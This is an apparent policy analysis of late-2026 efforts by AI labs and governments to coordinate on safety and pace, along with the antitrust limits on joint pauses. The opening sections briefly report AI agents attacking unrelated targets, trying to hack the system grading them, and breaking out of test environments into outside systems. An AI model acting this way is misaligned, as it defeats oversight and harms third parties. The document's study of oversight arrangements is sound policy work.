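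The order of events is evidence of competitive pressure only if no law or shared deadline could explain the timing. Competition would be a good explanation if a lab adopted a burdensome safeguard soon after losing recruits or customers to a rival that already had it, and before any government asked for it. Records of why candidates turned down job offers, which labs probably already collect, could show whether the safeguard influenced their decisions. It would also help to watch whether other labs keep a practice after its originator drops it. Anthropic's withdrawal of its unconditional commitment to pause offers a chance to do this, because OpenAI's framework still contains a promise to stop development at its Critical level. OpenAI has said it expects to revise the framework before any of its models reaches that level.

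## The White House accord and the labs' planned standards body

When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, it argued that no single developer could control the danger. In the autumn of 2026, the leading American labs tried to act together. Six companies signed an accord at the White House, three of them worked on a shared standards body, and Anthropic began letting outside evaluators work inside the company. These arrangements involve closer inspection than most of the labs' earlier promises, but none yet limits how fast a lab may develop AI.

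### What prompted the agreements

In July 2026, AI company staff issued a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei echoed its title in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face's systems that July. Amodei (2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could be catastrophic. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm might take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

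His other reason was the speed of AI progress. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He argues that if this continues unchecked, it could outpace researchers' ability to understand and control the resulting systems.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act as agents or deceive people to any great extent, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of later systems. He believes that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Gan's model follows the same logic but cannot confirm the size of the benefit.

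The essay contains a three-step plan:

1. Each frontier lab gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step alone and asked governments to require it of other labs.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

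Each step requires more parties to agree than the one before. Amodei notes that some useful agreements between labs are legally difficult and would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that Altman went further on September 23, telling the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. Six days later, OpenAI introduced a range of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant. The launch did not contradict Altman's statement, because a lab can sell more products while slowing its work on stronger models. But it left outsiders with no way to tell whether OpenAI had slowed down.

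### The terms of the White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

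1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

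The signatories also agreed to keep their models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, and to meet regularly to develop standards. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond a test environment.

The board committee may be the most useful layer. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). An internal team would not have solved that problem, since staff had already warned executives. Executives would find it harder to ignore a warning that also went to independent directors, although directors are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

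The accord itself contained no dates. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported, and met the six companies on December 3. The White House then published their deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
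|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to check. The standards are internal, so one company's may be much weaker than another's, and an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as designed. The audits themselves have no deadline, and companies need only "aim" to hold the board meeting. The dates still make it easier to hold the companies to their commitments, because anyone can ask on January 1 whether each has named an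 auditor.

Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering this. The prospect of regulation can deter companies from breaking the accord if they believe a breach would lead to it, but the administration has given them reason to doubt that it would. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the signing.

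The accord discourages a lab from skipping a test only if someone who can hurt the lab learns of the breach. Under the four layers, auditors report to the company's own board, not to its competitors or customers, so rivals would discover a shortcut no sooner than before. The accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects labs to do more research as it becomes safer.

### A self-regulatory body for frontier AI

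The idea for a standards body came from Hassabis, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing it before Amodei published his essay, as The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15. By the end of the month, the three companies had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and had considered several well-known people to run it.

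The labs modeled their planned body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms, whose authority over its members rests on federal law. They first wanted federal oversight as well, but Stan reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The labs then decided to go ahead without the government, so their body would lack FINRA's legal backing.

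The new body would have four main functions, according to Now Finance's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, a Chinese-language report:

- write voluntary safety and security standards for frontier models;
- support tests by third parties before deployment;
- set rules for how companies report safety incidents;
- decide what qualifications independent auditors need.

These functions would fill some of the gaps in the accord. A shared standard would let auditors check each company against more than its own rules, and certifying auditors would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one with little expertise. Common incident reports would let outsiders compare labs, which is hard while each company chooses what to disclose and when. But the auditors must be in place by the end of December, probably before the body exists.

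Several decisions will determine how much the standards body can do. The three companies were still discussing whether it would test models itself, which companies could join and how it would divide the work with existing institutions. It must also decide which models count as frontier models. A high threshold would spare small developers the cost, but a lab just below it could compete with members while avoiding their obligations. The founders had announced no enforcement powers. According to the latest public reports, from late September, they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

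Meta may stay out of the standards body. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Two weeks later Zuckerberg signed the accord, so Meta has accepted outside audits in principle. It may object to its competitors writing the rules. Zuckerberg could also have expected Meta to gain by staying out, as a lab does in the earlier pledge game if the members test anyway.

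But members may not keep to the standards if a competitor stays outside the body. If the body allowed an exception like OpenAI's adjustment clause, one careless outsider could lead members to loosen their own rules. Without such an exception, members would have to accept a competitive disadvantage until the outsider joined.

Customers could make membership more attractive, even without a law requiring it. If a bank or hospital group refused to buy models from uncertified companies, those companies would gain less by staying out. Certified auditors might have a similar effect, because the accord requires Meta to hire an auditor, and investors may ask whether that auditor meets the new body's standard.

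### Evaluators inside the lab

An embedded evaluator stays at the lab, with much the same access as an employee, whereas an auditor can visit, inspect records and leave. In Amodei's proposal, evaluators would check whether the lab keeps its commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment. They would examine the training process as well as finished models, so they might notice a problem months before pre-deployment testing begins.

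Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the deployment lag. An evaluator could do this by reporting whether a lab had stayed within an agreed limit, without revealing the lab's methods to its rivals. Labs currently have no such limit, so evaluators can verify a lab's own promises but not whether labs are keeping to a common pace.

Amodei said that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. He presented the White House accord as a move in the same direction, but its third layer requires only an external auditor or evaluator, which a company could satisfy with periodic visits. No other lab is publicly known to have matched Anthropic's commitment in full, though several have given METR access to internal models.

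Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, replies that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and backs the requirement with large fines. He thinks evaluators without such backing would more closely resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse. He argues that evaluators paid by Anthropic would depend on the company they are judging, and that those paid a fifth of what the staff at the next desk earn would eventually apply for jobs there. He cites advertisements for entry-level posts at Anthropic that pay around $400,000.

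He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Revocable access is a serious weakness because a lab has the most reason to end it when the findings are bad. If the public knew about the arrangement, though, rivals and regulators would have good reason to suspect trouble at a lab that suddenly ended it. A partial restriction, such as keeping evaluators away from one project, would be harder to notice.

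The pay gap also affects government inspectors, so legal authority would not remove it. Evaluators would probably be more independent if no single lab controlled their funding, they had a right to publish their main findings, and they were barred from joining the lab for some time after evaluating it. A rival could better judge how far to rely on the evaluators from these terms than from the phrase "employee-like access".

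In November Amodei also proposed principles for a law. It would require labs to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also control how fast capabilities advance and set speed limits to keep AI development from becoming fully self-improving. The accord partly covers assessment, audits and evaluators but does not address speed. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because it could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

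### The Paris Call and who signed what

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

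Sharing alerts could be valuable because it extends beyond one country and one trade group. The phrase "where appropriate" lets a company refuse a test without breaking its commitment, so outsiders would struggle to show that anyone had violated that part of the text.

A British agreement followed within weeks. Developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where King Charles III hosted the first meeting. The principles concern a "human-centred approach" to AI, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Auditors can measure little against such broad language.

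| Company | White House accord | Standards body | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Founder | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed | Founder | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Founder | Did not sign | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Reportedly opposed | Did not sign | Not reported |
| Microsoft | Did not sign | Not reported | Signed | Signed |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Signed | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

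OpenAI and Anthropic are involved in all four, while participation by their closest rivals varies. That variation may reflect national politics as much as attitudes to safety. Google, for instance, signed in Washington but not in Paris. Still, a lab cannot use any one agreement to confirm that all its main competitors have accepted the same duty. The accord comes closest to covering the American developers, but Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, and one signatory, Nvidia, is best known for selling chips to the others. No Chinese developer signed it.

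### How well the arrangements could restrain a lab

Cooperation is more likely to last when all close rivals take part, can see violations, and would lose more than they gain by breaking the agreement. To slow development, an arrangement must also be able to influence when models are released. The ratings below reflect how well each arrangement, as announced by its founders or signatories, meets these conditions.

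| Arrangement | Membership | Visibility of breaches | Penalties | Effect on release dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Fair: most leading US labs | Fair inside each company, poor outside | None | None required |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Uncertain: three founders | Potentially good, through incident reports and certified auditors | Not announced | Possible, if a failed test must delay a launch |
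| Embedded evaluators | Poor: one lab has fully committed | Potentially the best, since they see work before release | None beyond bad publicity | Indirect: they can warn but not block |
| Paris Call | Fair: ten companies, without Google or Meta | Poor for testing, better for serious incidents | None | None |

None of the four has a penalty that a lab could weigh against losing its lead. They differ much more in how easily someone could discover a breach. If the labs' only problem is that they distrust one another, better information about breaches could be enough to keep them cooperating. Otherwise, it helps only when a breach has consequences for the lab, such as losing customers or staff, or facing a new law.

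The accord could also improve safety without changing release dates. It may lead a company to find a dangerous fault it would have missed, or to fix one that executives had ignored. But that would not show that labs can coordinate on pace, which Amodei considers necessary.

In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps that binding oversight would need to fill. They include the lack of statutory powers to access models, independent verification of safety claims, controls on internal deployment, mandatory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and a power to stop companies. External auditors and embedded evaluators would help with verification, but an agreement that a company is free to leave cannot provide a power to stop it against its will.

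### The critics and the companies' replies

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals serve Anthropic. When Amodei called for everyone to slow down, the company was leading the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept the labs in their current order would protect its lead, and a legal duty to adopt practices Anthropic already follows would burden its competitors more. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise the plan if it ever conflicts with the company's interests. Anthropic's withdrawal of its earlier promise to pause makes that suspicion reasonable.

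An agreement that serves the labs' own interests can still be useful, because companies are more likely to keep terms that benefit them. In the formal models, cooperation lasts only when every participant prefers it to racing. An agreement does harm when participants gain at the expense of people who had no say in it, for example by excluding competitors or choosing a level of risk that suits the labs but not the public.

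Standards can entrench the companies that write them. The founders of the new body would help decide which models it covers, which tests are good enough and who may act as an auditor. Large labs can also spread the cost of compliance over far more sales than small ones can. The government's unpublished framework for reviewing models raises similar worries. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to release the framework and develop the rules openly.

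Based on the formal models, the harm from entrenchment is less clear than the critics suggest. In some of them, having fewer competitors reduces the pressure to race, so keeping newcomers out could reduce the danger while raising prices and concentrating power. Even then, the public would be relying on a few companies to use the weaker competition to improve safety rather than profits.

A related problem is who chooses the inspectors. OpenAI and Anthropic have called for outside checks while building private oversight systems. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) notes that this leaves open who will regulate dangerous models. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Karpf would rather see existing law enforced, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could do much more to hold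 AI companies liable for harm their products cause.

The companies' best reply is that they have asked to be regulated. The three labs first sought federal oversight for their standards body, and Amodei wants a law that would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. After signing the accord, he called it only "a start". This counters the charge that the labs simply want to avoid regulation, but it does not address the concern that they would shape it in their favour.

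Other signatories defended the accord as a way to earn public confidence. Zuckerberg said people needed to know that the technology works as intended, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that safety is how companies earn trust. Customers' trust gives a company a commercial reason to be careful. But much of the public's confidence is in AI as a whole, so a careless lab benefits from the reputation that careful labs build, and its failures damage that reputation for all of them. This gives labs another opportunity to free ride unless customers can tell which ones are careful.

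The administration was more satisfied, and David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Altman said OpenAI would delay going public until it could make safety decisions with confidence. The company was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Staying private may spare it some pressure from shareholders, but investors who pay that price will also expect rapid growth.

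### Whether releases have slowed

Release dates give no sign of a general slowdown so far:

| Lab | Before September 2026 | By the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview (limited release, by April); Fable 5 (June) | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 (spring); GPT-5.6 Sol (by July) | GPT-6 Astra (by early November); GPT-6.2 Astra (November) |

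Other companies also kept developing new models. Meta introduced its most capable models on October 12, in *Muse Wonder* (2026), and a day later Google described the training of a new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). OpenAI's new models were also much stronger in at least one dangerous ability. Both versions of Astra broke through the British AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol had never succeeded, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute ran those tests without active defenders or the models' usual safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access.

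Anthropic's six-week delay in November is the clearest case of a lab slowing down, but it did not halt all of the company's releases. Anthropic also introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that month.

These dates are a poor test of the autumn agreements. The first deadlines under the accord fall on December 31, and no one has yet reported that the standards body exists. Labs had probably begun developing the models they released in October and November before anyone signed an agreement. If a lab did cut back its capability research in September, customers might not notice until well into 2027. A postponed launch would not prove that a lab had slowed down either, because the lab could still be building stronger models for its own use.

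Even without these delays, a moderate slowdown would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. Suppose the leading labs together release an average of six important models a quarter, and pacing cuts this to 4.5. If releases came at random, a normal quarter would often have two or three more or fewer than six. It would take about 11 quarters for the shortfall to exceed what chance could easily explain (two standard deviations). Labs probably release models at more regular intervals, so a slowdown might show sooner, but not within three months. Embedded evaluators could detect it much earlier if labs let them report how much computing power goes into capability research.

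## What competition law lets rival labs agree on

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, helps explain why the autumn agreements set no speed limit. A pact that solved the labs' problem would work much like a cartel. Each member of a price cartel would gain by undercutting the others, so the members agree on a price, watch one another for cheating and punish it. A pact on testing or speed would also need agreed terms, monitoring and penalties, but the extra profit would come from a different source. In the first worked example above, two labs that both test earn 8 each instead of 4 because they avoid accidents, whereas members of a price cartel earn more because their customers pay more. A court may struggle to tell the two kinds of pact apart, since customers of labs that slowed down together would also wait longer for better models.

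### The rules in the United States and Europe

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff must prove an agreement, so a lab that delays a model on its own does not break section 1, even if its rivals then independently decide to do the same. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show harm to competition, the companies can answer that the agreement also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits. A few kinds of agreement, including joint limits on output, are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause would look like such a limit, since rivals would be promising one another not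 to build or launch new models.

Felstead, an antitrust researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, relies on two Supreme Court cases. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Court said that output limits are ordinarily illegal per se, but it did not apply that rule to the NCAA because teams cannot run a league without agreeing on some things. Instead, it weighed the effects of the NCAA's limits on televised games and still struck them down. Labs could use this exception for something they can only produce together, such as a common test. It helps them less with a pause, because each lab can build models without the others.

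In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. This makes joint restraint by the labs harder to defend, because the case for it rests largely on preventing harm to outsiders. A court can count more reliable products, or better information about them, as good for competition, but it has much less room to count the prevention of a disaster among people who never bought them. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient towards monitored pauses triggered by a failed test, given how large and widespread the risks are, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to take that chance.

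In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and its list of examples includes limits on "technical development". An agreement escapes the ban if it meets four conditions:

- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit;
- it restricts competition no more than necessary;
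- it leaves competition in a substantial part of the market.

European law lets companies defend even a serious restriction, but they rarely succeed. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike the AI labs' proposals, that agreement held back a technology that protected the public, but the case shows that the Commission may treat a limit on technical progress as a cartel. The EU also has a special exemption for joint research. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes its rationale that consumers get new or better products sooner. A pact to slow development would need to be justified by some other benefit.

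### Sharing a dangerous test result

Suppose a lab finds that its unreleased model can break out of a test environment, and it warns three rivals. A court would ask how the rivals could use the warning commercially. Describing the fault and how to fix it helps them protect their own models. But if the warning also discloses the lab's launch date, planned prices or lead over the others, the rivals may compete less hard.

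The labs can lower this risk by having a neutral body pass on only the technical details, warning companies outside the group as well, and each deciding alone how to respond. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that antitrust law should not stand in the way of legitimate sharing of information about cybersecurity threats. Reports of jailbreaks and attacks, which members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange, are close to the kind of information the agencies had in mind.

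Sharing a report of a new dangerous capability is legally riskier, because competitors learn about a product not yet on sale. A lab that withholds such a report for commercial reasons can therefore cite the legal risk instead.

### Adopting a common test

Courts readily accept that common tests benefit competition by helping customers compare products. The main legal worry is that companies will use a test to exclude competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court held that the companies were not immune from antitrust liability. AI labs could similarly shut out developers who publish their model weights by writing a test that only a company running its models on its own computers could pass.

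A court would ask who wrote the test, what evidence supports each requirement, and whether companies can still use a different test. Open membership, votes for customers and independent researchers, and a right of appeal reduce the legal risk. These features matter for the labs' planned standards body because its three founders are among the strongest competitors in the market it would cover. A 2004 US law gives some protection to standards bodies with open and balanced procedures, but not to the companies that take part in them. Courts must judge these bodies by the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses from a body that has notified the government.

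In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, one antitrust specialist thought a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns under existing law. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

### Refusing to release a model that fails

When labs agree to withhold a model that fails the test, they restrict what customers can buy. A court would ask whether withholding the model is a necessary part of a useful testing scheme or whether the scheme is mainly a way to limit output. The answer depends largely on who has to wait. If only the lab whose model failed has to wait, competition continues and rewards careful labs, because rivals can go on selling safer models and the lab has a commercial reason to fix its own.

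Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a broader scheme, which Felstead examines. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other labs, which pause work on similar models until the problem has a fix. This deals better with a danger that several labs share, but one company's failed test then reduces another company's output. The legal risk rises with the commitment:

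| How labs commit to pausing | Felstead's view of the legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each lab signs its own contract with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate, because the contracts together still act as a joint restraint |
| The labs sign a formal agreement with one another | High, because a court may treat it as illegal per se |

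The labs' defence would be stronger with a narrow danger threshold fixed in advance, an independent assessor and a quick retest after repairs. But Felstead points out that commitment, notice to rivals, verification and penalties, which make a pause more likely to hold, also give a plaintiff proof of an agreement and its terms.

Labs could avoid that difficulty by leaving enforcement to customers. An auditor could publish every result, and each bank, hospital or ministry could decide for itself whether to buy a model that had failed the audit. The labs would then need no agreement about releases. But they would also have no duty to hold such a model back, and the only penalty for releasing it would be the business they lost.

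### Limiting the speed of development

A joint limit on the speed of AI development carries the greatest legal risk. In the United States, the decisive question would be whether the limit is simply an agreement to produce less, because a court that found it was would not consider safety. The labs would argue that they were limiting dangerous experiments while still competing on price, reliability and new uses for existing models. That argument is stronger if the agreement covers one hazardous activity, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human control, than if it caps capability in general. The argument is also stronger if outside experts decide when the limit applies and if the limit expires on a fixed date.

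Under European law, the hardest condition to meet may be that the agreement leaves enough competition. In Gan's model, restraint achieves little unless it binds every lab, but a pact that binds every leading lab also leaves the least competition on speed. A pact between two of five labs would be easier to defend in court, but the other three labs could overtake those two.

### The lawsuit over the September statements

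Labs can face an antitrust claim without signing an agreement. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer to slow down and Altman's response as an acceptance. They cite Amodei's statement that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. They cite Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver as proof of intent.

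The plaintiffs complain that the companies slowed improvements to products on their own authority, and that this made subscriptions worth less. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. US antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying.

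On the public evidence, this looks hard to prove. Executives who praise one another's essays may each have decided separately what to do, and the labs released several new models that autumn. The case could still discourage cooperation, because it shows executives that a public statement in favour of slowing down may become evidence against them. They may then say less, and outsiders would know less about what the labs have agreed.

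The plaintiffs also want triple damages. If a slowdown reduced the value of 50 million subscriptions by $2 a month for six months, customers would lose $600 million and the companies could owe $1.8 billion. A lab that put the chance of losing at 10% would face an expected cost of at most $180 million. That is small beside the $30 billion OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise, so damages alone would hardly deter a lab that believed a catastrophe was near. Felstead gives more weight to the years of litigation, the further class actions and the state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

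### Whether the labs need an exemption

OpenAI's Lehane said that his company, Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no antitrust waiver to work together on safety, according to Claims Journal. Anthropic's Amodei thinks that some forms of coordination need government support. They can both be right, since talks about tests and standards carry much less antitrust risk than an agreement on the pace of development. If Lehane's lawyers agree with him, the current talks probably do not include a binding limit on that pace.

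Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, partly sides with Lehane. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he argues that the labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing legal routes offer some protection.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks to use until Washington provides leadership. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that the regulations would keep newcomers out and the exemption would then let the remaining companies stop competing with one another.

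Ferguson's argument is strong against a broad exemption, which the companies appear to have sought. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about one that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The argument is weaker against a narrow exemption, because being allowed to warn competitors about a dangerous fault gives a company little protection from them.

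### Ways to make coordination lawful

| Remedy | What it would do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Explain which kinds of cooperation the Justice Department and FTC consider low-risk | Does not bind courts, states or private plaintiffs |
| Review letter or advisory opinion | State whether an agency currently intends to challenge one specific proposal | Covers only the facts submitted, and private plaintiffs can still sue |
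| Statutory exemption | Protect the conduct it describes from antitrust suits | Hard to correct if Congress draws it badly |
| Government-led talks | Let officials hear from each lab and propose terms | Official encouragement is not legal immunity |
| A law that limits development | Replace the pact with a duty that every lab must obey | Congress has to pass it and decide where the limit lies |

Most of the specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or review letters. One specialist objected to excusing harm to competition because an agreement makes people safer. They thought the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably rules this out, and feared that companies would claim the same excuse for other social goals. Guidance would at least fill the gap left in 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their joint guidelines, which had recognised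 the benefits of some collaborations between competitors. In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several submissions asked for protection for safety work between AI labs.

The Banks–Schiff bill would let companies do more than share information. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, they could also coordinate "limited delays or restrictions" in response to defined security risks. They would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing, and a court could stop conduct that harmed competition or worsened the risks. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against China and stresses that it keeps the bans on price-fixing and monopolization. The bill could plausibly cover a joint delay while labs repaired a shared vulnerability, but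 it would be much harder to apply to an open-ended limit on AI progress. The sponsors' proposal was reportedly in the annual defence bill by September, but Claims Journal described the chances of any AI proposal passing in 2026 as slim.

Government-led talks offer limited protection from competition law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme to buy up surplus petrol. The Supreme Court said the officials' approval would not have made the scheme legal, because only Congress could grant immunity. Signing a pact on speed at the White House would not protect it either. Felstead considers a binding law the cleanest solution, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring, but also the least likely option in the near term.

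### The position of the authorities

US officials are sceptical of an exemption but have not ruled out cooperation. According to a Law360 headline, the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to protect their own market position. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that a senior American official had earlier said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The administration also brought six companies together for its accord, under which they meet regularly to develop standards. The administration seems willing to let labs discuss how to make models safe as long as they do not agree to slow down.

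European officials differ in emphasis. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing in September, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026), while the Commission's top antitrust enforcer argued that month that competition reduces the risks of AI. The two views are compatible if the law limits the pace of development and companies compete within those limits, which is roughly how the EU already handles testing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, notes that Europe had already written much of what Amodei wanted into law in August 2025.

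Companies that want to go beyond those duties together cannot get a waiver, so they have to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the four conditions. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, which makes the claim by Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, that Europe "has nobody to ask" slightly too strong. Companies would be making this judgment while regulators on both continents investigate whether parts of the AI industry are becoming monopolies, as Bologa (2026) reports in *AI Antitrust*.

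### How far the law is an excuse

Competition law is a poor explanation for how little joint testing labs do. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, and six companies have a written agreement to share safety information. Uncertainty about the law does slow such work. The Frontier Model Forum's members needed a year to prepare their agreement, and Anthropic had asked regulators in 2024 to explain what safety coordination the law allowed. Felstead argues that the possibility of a case can deter companies even if they would win it. Regulators could remove much of that fear by issuing guidance, without weakening the law.

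Under current US competition law, a careful lawyer would advise a lab not to sign a joint limit on development speed, however sincere its executives were. With an exemption, the labs would still have to agree on what triggers a slowdown, how to check that everyone had slowed, and what happens to a lab that cheats. The exemption would help with punishing cheating, because courts do not enforce illegal contracts, but a lawful pact could include penalties that a judge would uphold.

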